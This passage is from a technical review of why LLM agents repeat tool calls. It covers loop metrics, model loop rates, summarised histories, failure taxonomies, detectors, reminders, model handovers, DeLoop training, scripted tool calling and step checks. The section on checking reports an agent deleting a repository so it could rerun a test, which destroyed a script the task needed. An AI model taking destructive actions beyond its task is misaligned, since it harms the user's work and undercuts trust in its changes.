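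$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{l_{jk}\,=\,l_{ij}} (k-j)$$

Here $T$ is the total number of actions, $l_{ij}$ is a cycle from step $i$ to step $j$, and $l_{jk}$ is an identical cycle that follows immediately.

Suppose the agent in the plan-change job produces this trace:

| Step | Call | Observation | Exact repeat? | In the loop ratio? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read customer 12 | basic, no hold | No | No |
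| 2 | Read customer 12 | basic, no hold | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Set customer 12 to "standard" | ok | No | No |
| 4 | Read customer 12 | standard, no hold | No | No |
| 5 | Read customer 13 | basic, no hold | No | No |
| 6 | Read customer 12 | standard, no hold | Yes | No |

Step 4 repeats an earlier call but returns something new, so it isn't a loop under either rule. Step 6 matches step 4 exactly, but it doesn't count toward the loop ratio because the agent read another record in between. Under the exact-repeat rule, two of the six steps are loops and the run counts as looping. The loop ratio is 1/6, or about 17%.

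The loop ratio can also count steps that the exact-repeat rule does not. If every observation included the time, no two would be identical, so the exact-repeat rule would count nothing, while the loop ratio would still count step 2. But computing the loop ratio requires access to the state of the environment, which someone reading an agent's log may not have.

### Loop rates

Chen and colleagues took most of their measurements in CodeGym, which turns coding problems into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls. In one task, the agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server, got the position (3, 0), then ran the same search twice more and got the same position each time. The result could not change until the agent marked that server as visited, which it did only later.

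With its full history, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of CodeGym runs. When the harness replaced older steps with a summary each time the history passed 4,096 tokens, the figure was 57.3%, and with a limit of 2,048 tokens it was 64.7%. Most other models also looped more with summaries:

| Model | Loop rate, full history (%) | Loop rate, summaries (%) | Looping runs that failed (%) | Other runs that failed (%) |
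|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29 | 57 | 85 | 68 |
| Qwen3-14B | 33 | 43 | 71 | 48 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34 | 36 | 61 | 37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40 | 53 | 51 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21 | 34 | 48 | 12 |

The failure rates are for runs with summaries, and the rates for the two Qwen models come from separate sets of tasks. Summaries affected how often the other models looped, but Llama-3.1-8B looped in about 44% of runs with or without them.

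The averages for the Gemini models include short runs that didn't need a summary. On the 139 tasks that needed one, Gemini 3.1 Pro's loop rate rose from 33% to 62%.

The loop ratios in *TIDE* cover 17 models in five environments. These are some of them, in percent:

| Model | Frozen lake | Stacking blocks | Shopping | Sudoku | Household chores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63.3 | 51.0 | 17.5 | 15.7 | 10.4 |
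| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 32.0 | 15.8 | 36.7 | 22.5 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7 | 1.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| Phi-4 | 24.3 | 12.3 | 2.6 | 21.0 | 0.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.4 | 5.2 | 35.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.7 | 1.0 | 9.2 | 0.0 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Larger models mostly looped less, although the larger Qwen model did slightly worse in the frozen lake environment. Written reasoning had no consistent effect. Phi-4-reasoning looped much less than Phi-4 in three of the environments, but far more in the shopping environment.

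Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly looped at all here, whereas the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in a fifth of its CodeGym runs, even with its full history. The tasks and measures differ, so these results don't show that the newer model is worse. A 20-step run with one late repeat counts as a looping run in the loop rate but may add nothing to the loop ratio.

Loop rates depend on the environment as much as on the measure. Chen and colleagues also ran Qwen3-8B in four other environments, each with its own rule for detecting repeats. The model's loop rate was 55% in the household tasks and 97% in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, where it succeeded in fewer than 4% of tasks.

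### Loops and failure

Chen and colleagues compare failure rates for six models, and in all six, looping runs failed more often than other runs. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 48% of looping runs failed, compared with 12% of the rest. Loops waste steps, and a run in CodeGym ends after 30 rounds. Qwen3-8B's looping runs with summaries contained 6.5 loops on average. But an agent may also loop because it is already failing.

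An agent that can't find the answer keeps working, which gives it more chances to repeat a call. Loops also become more common at later steps. With the full history, about 2% of Qwen3-8B's first five steps were loops, compared with 14% of steps 16 to 20. A hard task could therefore lead to a long run that loops and fails, even if the loop didn't cause the failure.

With the full history, the odds of failure were 1.6 times as high for tasks with a loop as for tasks without one, and 2.0 times as high for tasks in which the agent repeated a call and got a new result. Repeated calls that return new results are useful, so their stronger link with failure probably reflects the difficulty of the task.

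A better test is to prevent the loops and see whether the agent succeeds more often. When the harness blocked repeated calls and returned the earlier result with a warning, the share of runs with an executed loop fell from 57.3% to 5.7%. The success rate hardly changed (25.3% compared with 25.1%). This test is not decisive either, because the agent kept proposing repeated calls and each blocked call still used a turn.

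When Chen and colleagues trained the models on examples of their own loops, Qwen3-8B's loop rate fell to 6.1%, again with almost no change in success. The success rates of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions rose by about 7 percentage points after the same training. Looping may have been lowering the larger models' success rates, but the training also made them finish in far fewer steps, so it changed more than their tendency to loop.

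### When the record of a call disappears

In the removal test described earlier, deleting the record of a call raised immediate repeats from 3.3% to 48.8%. This helps explain why summaries lead to more loops.

Removing a record also shortens the input, but Chen and colleagues ran a second test that rules out length as the explanation. They took 150 points where the agent had looped and prepared five versions of each history, all equally long:

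| What the history said about the earlier call | Samples that repeated it (%) |
|---|---|
| The call and its result, word for word | 15.3 |
| One line saying that the agent had made the call and what it returned | 17.6 |
| The same line, inside the summary | 16.5 |
| The result, without saying that the agent had made the call | 18.9 |
| Nothing | 43.3 |

The repeat rates are higher than 3.3% even with the record because these were all points where the agent had gone wrong. The wording of the record made little difference as long as it included the result.

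In another test, a note said that the agent had proposed the call but not run it. The agent still made the call in 74% of samples, the same as without the note. Adding what the call would return lowered this to 29%. So the agent was using the call's result, which a pure copying mechanism would not do.

The record became less effective as the run continued. The agent repeated the call in 4.9% of samples just after making it, but in 16.5% at the point where it had actually looped, even though the record was still there. The agent may use a record less well when it is further back, or the later steps may have been harder.

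Even a small chance of repeating a call adds up. If an agent had a 3.3% chance at each of 12 steps, about the average length of a full-history run, it would loop in roughly a third of runs:

$$1 - 0.967^{12} \approx 0.33$$

The calculation is rough because the 3.3% applies only to the latest call and the steps aren't independent, but it shows how an agent can use its record correctly nearly every time and still loop in 29% of runs.

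### Why a shorter history can help or hurt

Periodically clearing the history raised Qwen3-8B's average score in Wan and colleagues' tasks, but in CodeGym the same model succeeded in 25.1% of tasks with summaries, compared with 31.7% with its full history. The two results are compatible because shortening the history removes earlier calls that the agent may copy, but also removes the evidence that it has already done the work.

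Which loss matters more depends on whether the current situation shows the agent what it has already done. In the frozen-lake game, an agent can work out a route without learning anything new along the way. In *TIDE*, several models did worse at this game when they had their full history than when they saw only the task and the latest observation. In the server task, by contrast, the agent needs to remember that its last search found (3, 0) and that it hasn't marked that server yet.

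This explanation fits the results, but no experiment has measured both effects in the same runs. The DeLoop data show only slight signs of weaker imitation. With summaries, exact repeats rose from 6.6% to 24.8% of Qwen3-8B's actions, while near-duplicates (calls to the same tool with different arguments, where either the change was small or the result was the same) fell from 46.7% to 34.3%. Much of that fall occurred because exact repeats made up a larger share of all actions. Among the remaining actions, near-duplicates fell only from 50% to about 46%. They were also more common in successful runs than in failed ones, so many were probably useful.

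If this explanation is right, a harness should remove the old calls and keep the facts. In the plan-change job, it could replace the 37 updates with one line recording that customers 1 to 37 are done. The test with five histories supports this for a single step, since one line prevented repeats almost as well as the full record. The evidence from whole runs is less encouraging. Agents looped in 62.7% of runs when their summaries included a ledger of tried actions, slightly more than with ordinary summaries, and in 52.0% when the summaries included a trace of every executed call. Chen and colleagues conclude that the agent often fails to use a record it has. A long ledger may also be harder to use than one line about the call in question.

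### Repetition in failure taxonomies

Failure taxonomies sort failed runs or steps by type, whereas loop counts also include successful runs. Chen and colleagues cite two earlier examples of failure taxonomies. AgentBench, a benchmark of agents in interactive environments, found that agents ran out of steps mainly because they repeated earlier content. MAST, a taxonomy for multi-agent systems, lists step repetition as a type of failure.

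*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) classified 6,967 mistakes in software-engineering and computer-use runs. Human annotators identified the mistakes, and a language model sorted them into types. Faulty actions made up 45.1% of the total, and repeated actions were among the most common types of faulty action.

In *WORLDBENCH*, Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on everyday office work in seven languages, such as updating a spreadsheet and then writing an email. They inspected 400 failed runs by hand and attributed 19.1% to redundant inspection, in which the agent reads the same file repeatedly without acting. Agents did this even though the instructions said that reading a file twice was wasteful.

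*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) studied 120 runs by three bug-fixing agents and labeled how each action related to the next. Repeats of the same action with the same parameters made up 10.6% of pairs of consecutive actions for RepairAgent, 5.6% for AutoCodeRover and 1.2% for OpenHands. All three agents repeated themselves more in failed runs, but the sample included only about ten successful runs per agent, and RepairAgent used GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

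| Study | What counts as repetition | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The same call with the same result, at any distance | All actions by Qwen3-8B with full history | 6.6% |
| Bouzenia and Pradel | The same action twice in a row | Pairs of consecutive actions | 1.2–10.6% |
| Ranaldi and colleagues | Rereading a file without acting | Failed runs | 19.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Rerunning a failed action without meaningful change | Mistakes | Part of the 45.1% for faulty actions |

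These shares can't be averaged or ranked because the two studies count different things. Rereading a file would count as a failure pattern for Ranaldi and colleagues, but Rahman and colleagues don't treat reading as a mistake. Ranaldi and colleagues count a run with ten repeated commands as one failed run, while Rahman and colleagues may count ten mistakes in it. Rahman and colleagues also spread repetition over several groups, with separate types for redoing finished steps, rediscovering known facts, reasoning in circles and failing to stop. Two language models sorted the mistakes, and they often disagreed about the exact type but agreed much better on the broader groups.

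The taxonomy also suggests that some repetition comes from earlier mistakes. The sorting model classified only 35% of faulty actions as new mistakes and the rest as consequences of earlier ones. For example, an agent that has misdiagnosed a bug may rerun a failing command because it is still acting on the wrong diagnosis.

Mistakes of any kind tended to cluster. In the software-engineering runs, 40.4% of steps were wrong after a wrong step, compared with 3.0% after a correct one. In computer use, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%. Rahman and colleagues say that a wrong step makes the next one 11 to 14 times likelier to be wrong. This clustering is weak evidence of self-conditioning, and the planted-error experiments are a better test, because a lasting misunderstanding or a difficult stretch of the task would also produce clusters.

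### Loops caused by the harness

A benchmark usually stops an agent after a fixed number of steps, so its logs can't show a run that would never have ended. Such a run requires both a model that keeps going and a harness that fails to stop it. Hou and colleagues found one example in Bisheng, an open-source project whose harness calls the model again whenever the model's reply ends in a tool request. If the model asks for a web search, the harness adds the request and a tool message to the history and sends the longer text back to the model. That part of the code doesn't limit the number of calls or the time they take.

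Popular agent frameworks offer such limits, but developers may leave them out, set them badly or apply them to the wrong part of the code. Hou and colleagues confirmed unbounded loops in about 0.7% of the projects they searched. They checked how many of their tool's 74 warnings were correct, but this can't show how many loops the tool missed. The 0.7% is the share of projects with a flaw in their code, not the share of runs that looped, so it can't be compared with the 29% in CodeGym.

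A step limit prevents runaway costs but doesn't help the agent finish. When Ranaldi and colleagues raised the limit from 30 steps to 50, scores rose by less than two percentage points. They say the agents used the extra steps for more repeated inspections and unproductive edits.

### What a count of repeats misses

An agent can vary its calls and still ignore what it has learned. Bouzenia and Pradel looked for results that had little or no effect on the next action, such as search results that the agent didn't use in its next proposed fix. They made up about 5% of results for OpenHands and 6% for RepairAgent, but 26% for AutoCodeRover. OpenHands almost never repeated an action exactly, so a loop detector would have flagged little. The labels depend on human judgment, though, and a result can be useful several steps later without affecting the next action.

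An agent can go wrong without repeating a call. In one run, RepairAgent submitted an empty fix by mistake and received an observation that the fix was empty. Instead of writing a real fix, it then analyzed how the code handled empty function arguments.

The final steps of a log may not show the problem either. Rahman and colleagues found that the last step looked correct on its own in about 84% of failed software-engineering and computer-use runs. The agent could have started from a wrong result many steps earlier and handled everything after that properly.

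Neither loop measure would detect the wrong update to customer 38. A failure taxonomy could include it, but under any of several types. Rahman and colleagues have separate types for ignoring evidence from earlier in the run, overlooking information in an observation, ignoring a constraint from the start, and ceasing to apply a constraint later. To estimate how common autopilot errors are, annotators would also have to record whether each wrong step continued the pattern of the steps before it, which none of these taxonomies requires.

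## Detecting and reducing loops

Besides limiting the number of steps, a harness can detect a loop as it happens and block the call, warn the agent or bring in another model. Developers can also train the model to loop less, or redesign the task so that the model makes fewer similar calls.

### Exact-match detectors

OpenHands, one of the coding agents that Bouzenia and Pradel studied, has a "stuck detector" that is on by default. It checks the steps since the user's last message and flags the run if the same action returns the same observation four times, the same action fails three times, or two action-observation pairs alternate for six cycles. The harness can then stop the run.

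A rule like this takes little compute, but it misses many loops. Chen and colleagues' server-counting agent ran the same search only three times, too few to trigger it. The detector also compares the thoughts the agent writes alongside its actions, so it could apparently miss a loop if the agent worded each thought differently.

A lower detection threshold catches loops sooner but also flags more repetition that is useful. In *Stop Going in Circles*, about a third of runs with a repeated step went on to succeed, so a harness that stopped every such run would lose those successes. When Chen and colleagues ended runs as soon as a detector flagged them as stuck, Qwen3-8B's success rate in CodeGym fell from 25.1% to 21.7%.

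Developers can make exceptions for tools that agents normally call repeatedly, such as one that checks whether an export has finished. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, lets them record repeated calls to such a tool without blocking the calls. It also lets them choose which of a tool's inputs must match for two calls to count as the same.

Blocking a repeated call is riskier than flagging it, because the harness must act before the call runs, when there is no way to tell whether the result would be new. About 30% of the calls that Qwen3-8B repeated in CodeGym returned something new. Suppose the agent in the plan-change job reads customer 12, changes the plan, and reads the record again to confirm the change. A blocker that returned the stored result would show the old "basic" plan, and the agent might conclude that its update had failed. Discarding stored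 results after each of the agent's writes would prevent this, but the results could still be out of date if someone else was editing the records too.

### Reminders

A harness can instead point out the problem and leave the decision to the agent. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) tested this with ToolPulse, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. When ToolPulse detects a problem, it usually adds a short message to the next observation.

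Three models each attempted 90 bug-fixing tasks in Python, C++ and Java, once without reminders and once with each of four kinds of reminder, for a total of 1,350 runs. The table covers the 1,080 runs with reminders. For most of the alarms, another language model, Kimi-K3, judged whether the alarm was valid and whether the agent made a substantive change in its next three steps.

| What triggered the alarm | Alarms | Judged valid | Substantive change |
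|---|---|---|---|
| Three identical calls in a row | 164 | Not judged | 20 |
| The same error twice, with no change to the code or setup in between | 154 | 110 | 100 |
| The same series of action types three times in a row | 48 | 29 | 19 |
| Three similar stretches of steps, compared by features such as tool, arguments and output length | 1,841 | 1,134 | 699 |

For the three judged types, agents made a substantive change after 61.6% to 90.9% of valid alarms. They did much worse after alarms about identical calls, the type closest to a loop, partly because the standard was stricter. Any later series of identical calls in the same run counted as a failure to change.

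These rates don't show how many agents would have changed course anyway. On three occasions in a pilot study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the same call twice in a row, received no reminder, and moved on at the next step. Yang and colleagues therefore raised the threshold for identical calls from two to three.

The reminders hardly affected the number of bugs fixed. The agents fixed 101 of 270 without reminders and between 99 and 105 with them, depending on the kind of reminder. An agent can stop repeating itself and still not understand the bug. Without reminders, DeepSeek-V4-Pro fixed slightly more bugs than Qwen3.6-27B (38 versus 35 of 90), although it triggered the similar-stretches alarm almost twice as often per step.

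The plainest reminder, which only described the behavior, produced the highest overall rate of substantive changes (68%), compared with 53–59% for fixed advice, a structured data format and advice from a second model. The comparison is rough because the agents with a second model triggered far more alarms, often on consecutive steps. Fixed advice seemed to help when the correction was obvious, such as reading a file before editing it, but that result comes from only 30 alarms.

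Kimi-K3 judged 700 of the 1,841 similar-stretches alarms (38%) invalid. A false alarm can also do harm. In one pilot task, the testing tool pytest was missing, and the agent without reminders installed it, while the agent with reminders first tried to write alternative code and installed pytest only after more failures. A repeated failure doesn't always mean an agent is stuck, because developers often cause errors on purpose while debugging, for example to reproduce a bug.

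### Handing over to another model

When an agent is stuck in a loop, another model may be able to choose what to do next. *Stop Going in Circles* tests this with a method called LoopRoute. It uses Jev, a fast decision model that scores a list of possible actions without writing out any reasoning. The harness counts how often Jev has taken each action in each state, where the state includes details such as location and inventory. When Jev proposes an action it has already taken twice in the same state, the harness rejects the proposal and has a larger language model choose up to two actions before Jev resumes control.

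In one household task, Jev had to put a cool tomato in a microwave. It put in an uncooled one, then kept opening, closing and examining the microwave. When it proposed to examine the microwave for a third time in the same state, the language model took over, opened the door and took the tomato out. Jev finished the task at step 34, whereas on its own it had run out of steps at 100.

The table gives success rates in percent. The last two rows are averages over seven language models.

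| Who chose the actions | Household chores | Map navigation | Cooking game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 78 | 39 | 54 |
| Jev, with repeated actions replaced by its next choice | 89 | 62 | 66 |
| Jev, with brief handovers | 99 | 99 | 84 |
| The language model throughout | 99 | 100 | 94 |

Replacing repeated actions helped, but Jev often still didn't choose actions that led to a solution. In the navigation task, replacement cut excess repeats from 5,462 to 42. With handovers to one of the language models, 282 excess repeats remained, but Jev solved 97% of the tasks, compared with 62% when the harness only replaced repeats.

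The timing of the handovers also mattered. Success in navigation was 99% when repetition triggered the handover to the language model, but 74% when the language model took over at random moments for about as many actions in total. Each random handover lasted one action, while those triggered by repetition lasted up to two, which may explain part of the difference.

These handovers worked because the second model could solve nearly every task by itself. Their main advantage was price, as the average task cost 31–71% less than with the language model in control throughout. OpenRouter offers a similar option that runs a single turn on a stronger model. An agent that already uses the strongest model available can't hand over to a better one, although a different model might still stop the repetition.

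A handover can also come too late. GPT-6 Astra solved all 100 cooking games on its own but only 83 when it shared control with Jev. In each of the other 17, Jev had taken an irreversible action, such as destroying an ingredient.

### Training on the way out of a loop

Chen and colleagues' training method, DeLoop, uses the agent's own runs as examples. Many agents that enter a loop eventually do something else. For each looping action $a_t$, the method finds the first later action that is neither a repeat nor the same call:

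$$y^- = a_t, \qquad y^+ = a_{t'}, \qquad t' = \min\{u > t : s_u = 0,\ \kappa(a_u) \neq \kappa(a_t)\}$$

Here $s_u = 0$ means that step $u$ is not a looping action, and $\kappa$ removes formatting differences, as in the loop definition. Direct preference optimization, as in Wan and colleagues' method, then trains the model to prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$, given the history just before the loop. In the server task, $y^-$ is the repeated search that returned (3, 0), and $y^+$ is the later call that marked that server as visited.

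The procedure needs no correct answers, so it can use failed runs, which supplied 83% of the 8,000 training pairs for Qwen3-8B. But it assumes that the later action would have been sensible earlier. That is clearly true for marking the server, but less clear if the agent learned something in between.

The table compares DeLoop with other methods on Qwen3-8B. All the agents used summaries of their history.

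| Method | Runs with a loop (%) | Success (%) | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 57.3 | 25.1 | 15.0 |
| Duplicate blocker | 5.7 | 25.3 | 14.7 |
| Reflexion, in which a stuck agent criticizes its own behavior | 55.3 | 24.3 | 14.6 |
| More random sampling | 63.3 | 29.3 | 17.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for each looping action | 15.0 | 24.7 | 6.4 |
| DeLoop | 6.1 | 25.9 | 4.7 |
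| DeLoop, plus pairs from other environments | 10.1 | 30.3 | 5.9 |
| Pairs from other environments only | 55.3 | 31.3 | 15.1 |

The blocker kept repeated calls from running, but the agent still proposed them in 71% of tasks, about the same as without the blocker. DeLoop reduced that share to 14%. The agent also used slightly more tokens with the blocker than without it.

DeLoop also made the agent less likely to repeat a call when doing so was useful. Looping actions fell from 24.9% to 2.5% of steps, while repeats that returned something new fell from 10.6% to 5.8%. When an earlier repeat had returned a new result, making another try reasonable, the agent tried again 36% of the time after training, down from 52% before. An agent that had to poll a server or confirm its updates might need some of those repeats.

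### Why fewer loops need not mean more solved tasks

The rows with the highest success rates include some of the highest loop rates. More random sampling and training only on pairs from other environments left the agent looping in more than half of its runs, but it solved more tasks than with DeLoop alone. Each test used 300 tasks, so chance could explain part of a difference of four or five points, but the loop rate is still a poor predictor of success here.

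One reason is that an agent can avoid loops by doing less. Chen and colleagues put this in a simple inequality. Suppose that each action after the first summary has a probability of at least $\delta$ of being a repeat, because the agent can't tell old actions from new ones. If it takes $W$ such actions on average, it makes at least $\delta W$ looping actions. To keep that number at or below $\varepsilon$, it must therefore satisfy

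$$W \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

If a quarter of an agent's actions are repeats, keeping its average to half a looping action per task limits it to two actions after the summary. The only other way to reduce looping is for the agent to get better at telling repeats from new actions, which lowers $\delta$.

DeLoop seems to do some of both. The agent looped less often at every stage of a run, so shorter runs can't explain the whole improvement. But the training mostly taught the agent what to avoid. When Chen and colleagues stopped agents just before a loop and looked at their next action, the trained agent chose the recorded way out about as often as before training (19% versus 21%), while it submitted a final answer 24% of the time, up from 4%.

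In one variant with a higher learning rate, loops fell to 0.7% of runs, but the agent took only 1.6 steps per task and its success rate dropped to 19.3%.

Answering early did not necessarily reduce accuracy. On the 164 tasks where the DeLoop agent finished within four steps on average, it solved 30.1% of runs, taking an average of 2.7 steps. The untrained agent solved the same share but took 13 steps on average. The extra steps apparently didn't help, whether or not they included loops, which suggests that the agent failed the other runs because it lacked the ability to solve them. Avoiding the extra steps still saves time and money.

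More capable agents benefited more from reducing loops. DeLoop reduced Qwen3-32B's loop rate from 38.5% to 12.9% and raised its success rate from 37.7% to 44.8%. Qwen3-14B's success rate rose by about as much. Both models regained most of the success they had lost with summaries, so they probably could have solved some of these tasks if they hadn't wasted their limited number of rounds. The newer Qwen3.5-9B also improved, from 49.7% to 55.3%, so size isn't the only factor. In ScienceWorld, where Qwen3-8B could do almost nothing, training with the mixed pairs reduced loops from 97% to 84% of runs, but success fell from 3.5% to 1.5%.

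### Repetitive runs in training data

Training can also teach a model to loop. Developers often train agents on successful runs, but an agent can loop for a while and still succeed, particularly on an easy task. Training on such a run rewards the repeated steps along with the useful ones.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on coding agents in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*. In their method, a smaller student model starts a task and a stronger expert model takes over partway through. They kept only runs whose code passed all the tests, and trained the student on the expert's part. They then removed any run that contained three identical actions in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands.

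This filter removed 8.5% of the runs for a model with 7 billion parameters and 3.6% for one with 32 billion. The table shows the percentage of software problems the models solved. The two sizes were tested on different versions of the benchmark, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Student | Before this training | Trained with the filter | Trained without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
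| 7 billion parameters | 13.3 | 17 | 11 |
| 32 billion parameters | 31.2 | 40 | 36.4 |

Without the filter, the smaller model performed worse than before. A small share of repetitive runs can have a large effect because each contains many nearly identical actions that push the model in the same direction.

The filter may not have worked by preventing loops, though. GPT-5 sorted the larger model's failures by cause. Among those that ended without a submitted fix, it attributed 54% to loops when the training data had been filtered and 51% when it hadn't. GPT-5 saw only the last 20 turns of each run, so it could have missed earlier loops. Lauffer and colleagues also didn't test whether removing equally long runs without repetition would have helped.

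### One script instead of many calls

The plan-change job hardly needs a model to make 50 separate decisions. Anthropic offers a feature for such cases, described in Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*. Claude writes a program that calls the tools, and the program runs in a separate, restricted environment. At each tool call the program pauses, receives the result and continues. Only its final output goes into the transcript. For the 50 customers, the program could be:

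```python
for number in range(1, 51):
    customer = read_customer(number)
    if customer["plan"] == "basic" and not customer.get("contract_hold"):
        set_plan(number, "standard")
```

The model decides once how to handle holds, before it has seen any updates, and the program applies that decision to every customer. When the program reaches customer 38, the model has no run of 37 earlier updates to imitate. A program can also check repeatedly whether an export has finished, without filling the transcript with those checks.

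Anthropic's figures measure cost and accuracy, not whether scripts prevent autopilot errors. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, the feature reduced billed input tokens by about 38% with no change in accuracy. On two web-research benchmarks, it improved performance by an average of 11% and used 24% fewer input tokens. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent makes only one or two calls per turn, scores stayed the same and costs rose by about 8%.

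Anthropic recommends the feature for work such as looking up 20 records, but not when the model has to reason about each result before choosing the next call. Manus's résumé reviews may require that kind of reasoning, because a script can fetch 20 résumés but a simple rule can't judge them well.

A script keeps the model from drifting into a wrong pattern, but one wrong rule in the script can affect every record. If the script looks up "contract_hold" but the database calls the field "hold_status", `get` finds nothing, Python treats the missing value as "no hold", and the program upgrades every customer on the basic plan. The database returns "ok" each time, and the individual records never reach the transcript, so the model sees no hold flag that could reveal the mistake.

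An agent working step by step and a script may make the same number of errors on average. Suppose a job involves five customers with holds. If the agent has an independent 1% chance of getting each hold wrong, it averages 0.05 errors per job, and about 4.9% of jobs contain at least one error. If the script has a 1% chance of a fault that affects all five holds, it also averages 0.05 errors per job, but every hold is wrong in 1% of jobs.

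A consistent fault is easier to find because a trial on one customer with a hold would expose it. The script could also report how many customers it skipped. A count of zero would be suspicious if the user had mentioned holds.

Restarting a script can also cause repetition. If a tool takes more than about four minutes to respond, Claude's program receives a timeout error, and Claude typically tries the call again. If it reruns the whole program instead, it repeats every call that already succeeded. The program above would skip customers it had already moved, because their plan is no longer "basic". A program that charged each customer would need to record each charge to avoid repeating it.

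## Checking each step

Preventing loops wouldn't prevent the wrong update to customer 38, because the agent doesn't repeat a call there. Something has to compare the update with the evidence, either before the write or soon after it. Checks differ mainly in what they consult:

| What the check consults | For customer 38 | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own judgement | The agent asks itself whether the update is right | Anything it has already misjudged |
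| Current documentation | The agent looks up how the update tool works | The hold, and anything the documentation leaves out |
| The resulting state | The agent reads the record again after the update | An update that worked but should not have happened |
| Independent attempts | Several separate calls decide what to do, and the harness takes a vote | Errors that the calls have in common |

### The model's own judgement

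In the running-sum task, Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their previous total at every turn and, if necessary, add up the whole history again before processing the new word. Gemma3 models that wrote out their working became more accurate in the early turns, but the rechecks filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed more sharply. Qwen3's thinking models hardly improved. They often failed at the recheck itself, sometimes through arithmetic errors. The recheck is another long calculation by the same model, and it gets longer with every turn.

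Coding agents can do better than this because they can run their programs. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 ways of organizing such checks, using seven coding models and about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks. Without any prompting, the agents seldom checked as they went. Only 6–14% of the turns in which they edited a file led to a recognizable check before the next edit. The table gives the change in the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the models, with a range for the variants of each design:

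| Design | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction at the start to check the work | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| A request to recheck when the agent tries to finish | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
| Review by a separate model | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

The separate model was cheap. It started with a fresh context, ran its own tests and reported what it found, but it couldn't change the work. This design, including the repairs that followed, cost 1.00 to 1.25 times as much as using no check. Designs that rejected the agent's first attempt to finish and told it to keep working cost 1.48 to 1.76 times as much, and mostly gained less.

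In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a pattern to find dates in a log, tested it and declared the job done. When the reviewer tried a line with the date before the IP address, the pattern missed the date. The agent had apparently tested only the cases it wrote the pattern to handle.

The reviewer was a different model from the agent and had not done the work itself, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. Giving the reviewer the agent's full transcript brought no consistent benefit and raised the cost of the review by 29–43%, so a reviewer may not need to see how the agent reached its result. Similarly, people checking a page for the second time did better when they couldn't see their first marks.

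Checking can also do damage if it changes files, so read-only checks are safer. In another task, an instruction to test the work led Qwen3.7-Max to delete a repository so it could run a test from scratch. This removed a script the task required, and the agent failed a task it had passed without the instruction.

### Current documentation

When a tool has changed, an agent can't work out how it now behaves from memory or judgement. Xu and colleagues tested several remedies on agents that had run an earlier task before a tool changed without notice. Where the table gives two figures for model calls, the second is for incomplete documentation.

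| Remedy | Success, complete documentation (%) | Success, incomplete documentation (%) | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 23 | 4.0 / 4.8 |
| A version number and an update notice | 50 | Not tested | 3.9 |
| An instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation before writing | 29 | Not tested | 4.0 |
| The same instruction beside the final request | 99 | 25 | 3.7 / 5.1 |
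| An instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91 | 69 | 6.5 / 10.6 |
| Every write returns the stored object | 79 | Not tested | 4.6 |

The update notice gave the date of the change and referred agents to the documentation for details, but agents searched the documentation before writing in only 7% of runs.

The instruction in the system prompt made things worse. Agents followed it in 98% of the earlier tasks but in only 4% of the final ones, although it applied to both. Xu and colleagues didn't establish why. Perhaps the earlier search made a new one seem unnecessary. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash wrote that it could search the documentation again but already knew the format from last time. The earlier search also left the old documentation in the transcript, where the agent could copy from it.

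Every agent searched when the same sentence was placed beside the final request. The position of the documentation also mattered. Agents succeeded in 99% of tasks when it was part of the request, but in only 54–55% when it was in the system prompt or the tool's description. An instruction next to the request is harder to treat as already done, though it may also have more effect because it is recent.

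When the documentation was incomplete, every agent again searched, but the success rate was only 25%. The documentation defined priority as a number from 1 to 4 without specifying whether 1 or 4 was the highest, so the agents could not find this out even though they carried out the check as instructed.

Searching also adds work when the tool hasn't changed. Agents with valid experience succeeded every time anyway, but the instruction raised their model calls per task from 2.9 to 3.6 and their input by 40%.

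### Reading back the result

A read-back doesn't depend on the documentation. If an agent asks for the highest priority and the stored task is marked "Lowest", the agent can try the other end of the scale. This is why read-back still helped when the documentation was incomplete, raising success from 23% to 69%.

The read-back instruction did not stop agents from copying the old call. With complete documentation, 84% still used the old form in their first write and corrected it afterwards. Read-back therefore corrects errors only after the write, which is too late if the write has sent an email or charged a customer. Agents also needed more calls, 6.5 and 10.6 per task, compared with about three for agents with valid experience and no such instruction. Some of the extra calls were corrections, so a read-back that finds nothing wrong should add fewer.

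Agents that saw a wrong result did not always fix it. When the documentation was incomplete, every agent read back its write and 90% wrote again, but only 69% ended with the right result. Muse-Glimmer-30B succeeded in 21% of these tasks, and the other five models in 67% to 96%.

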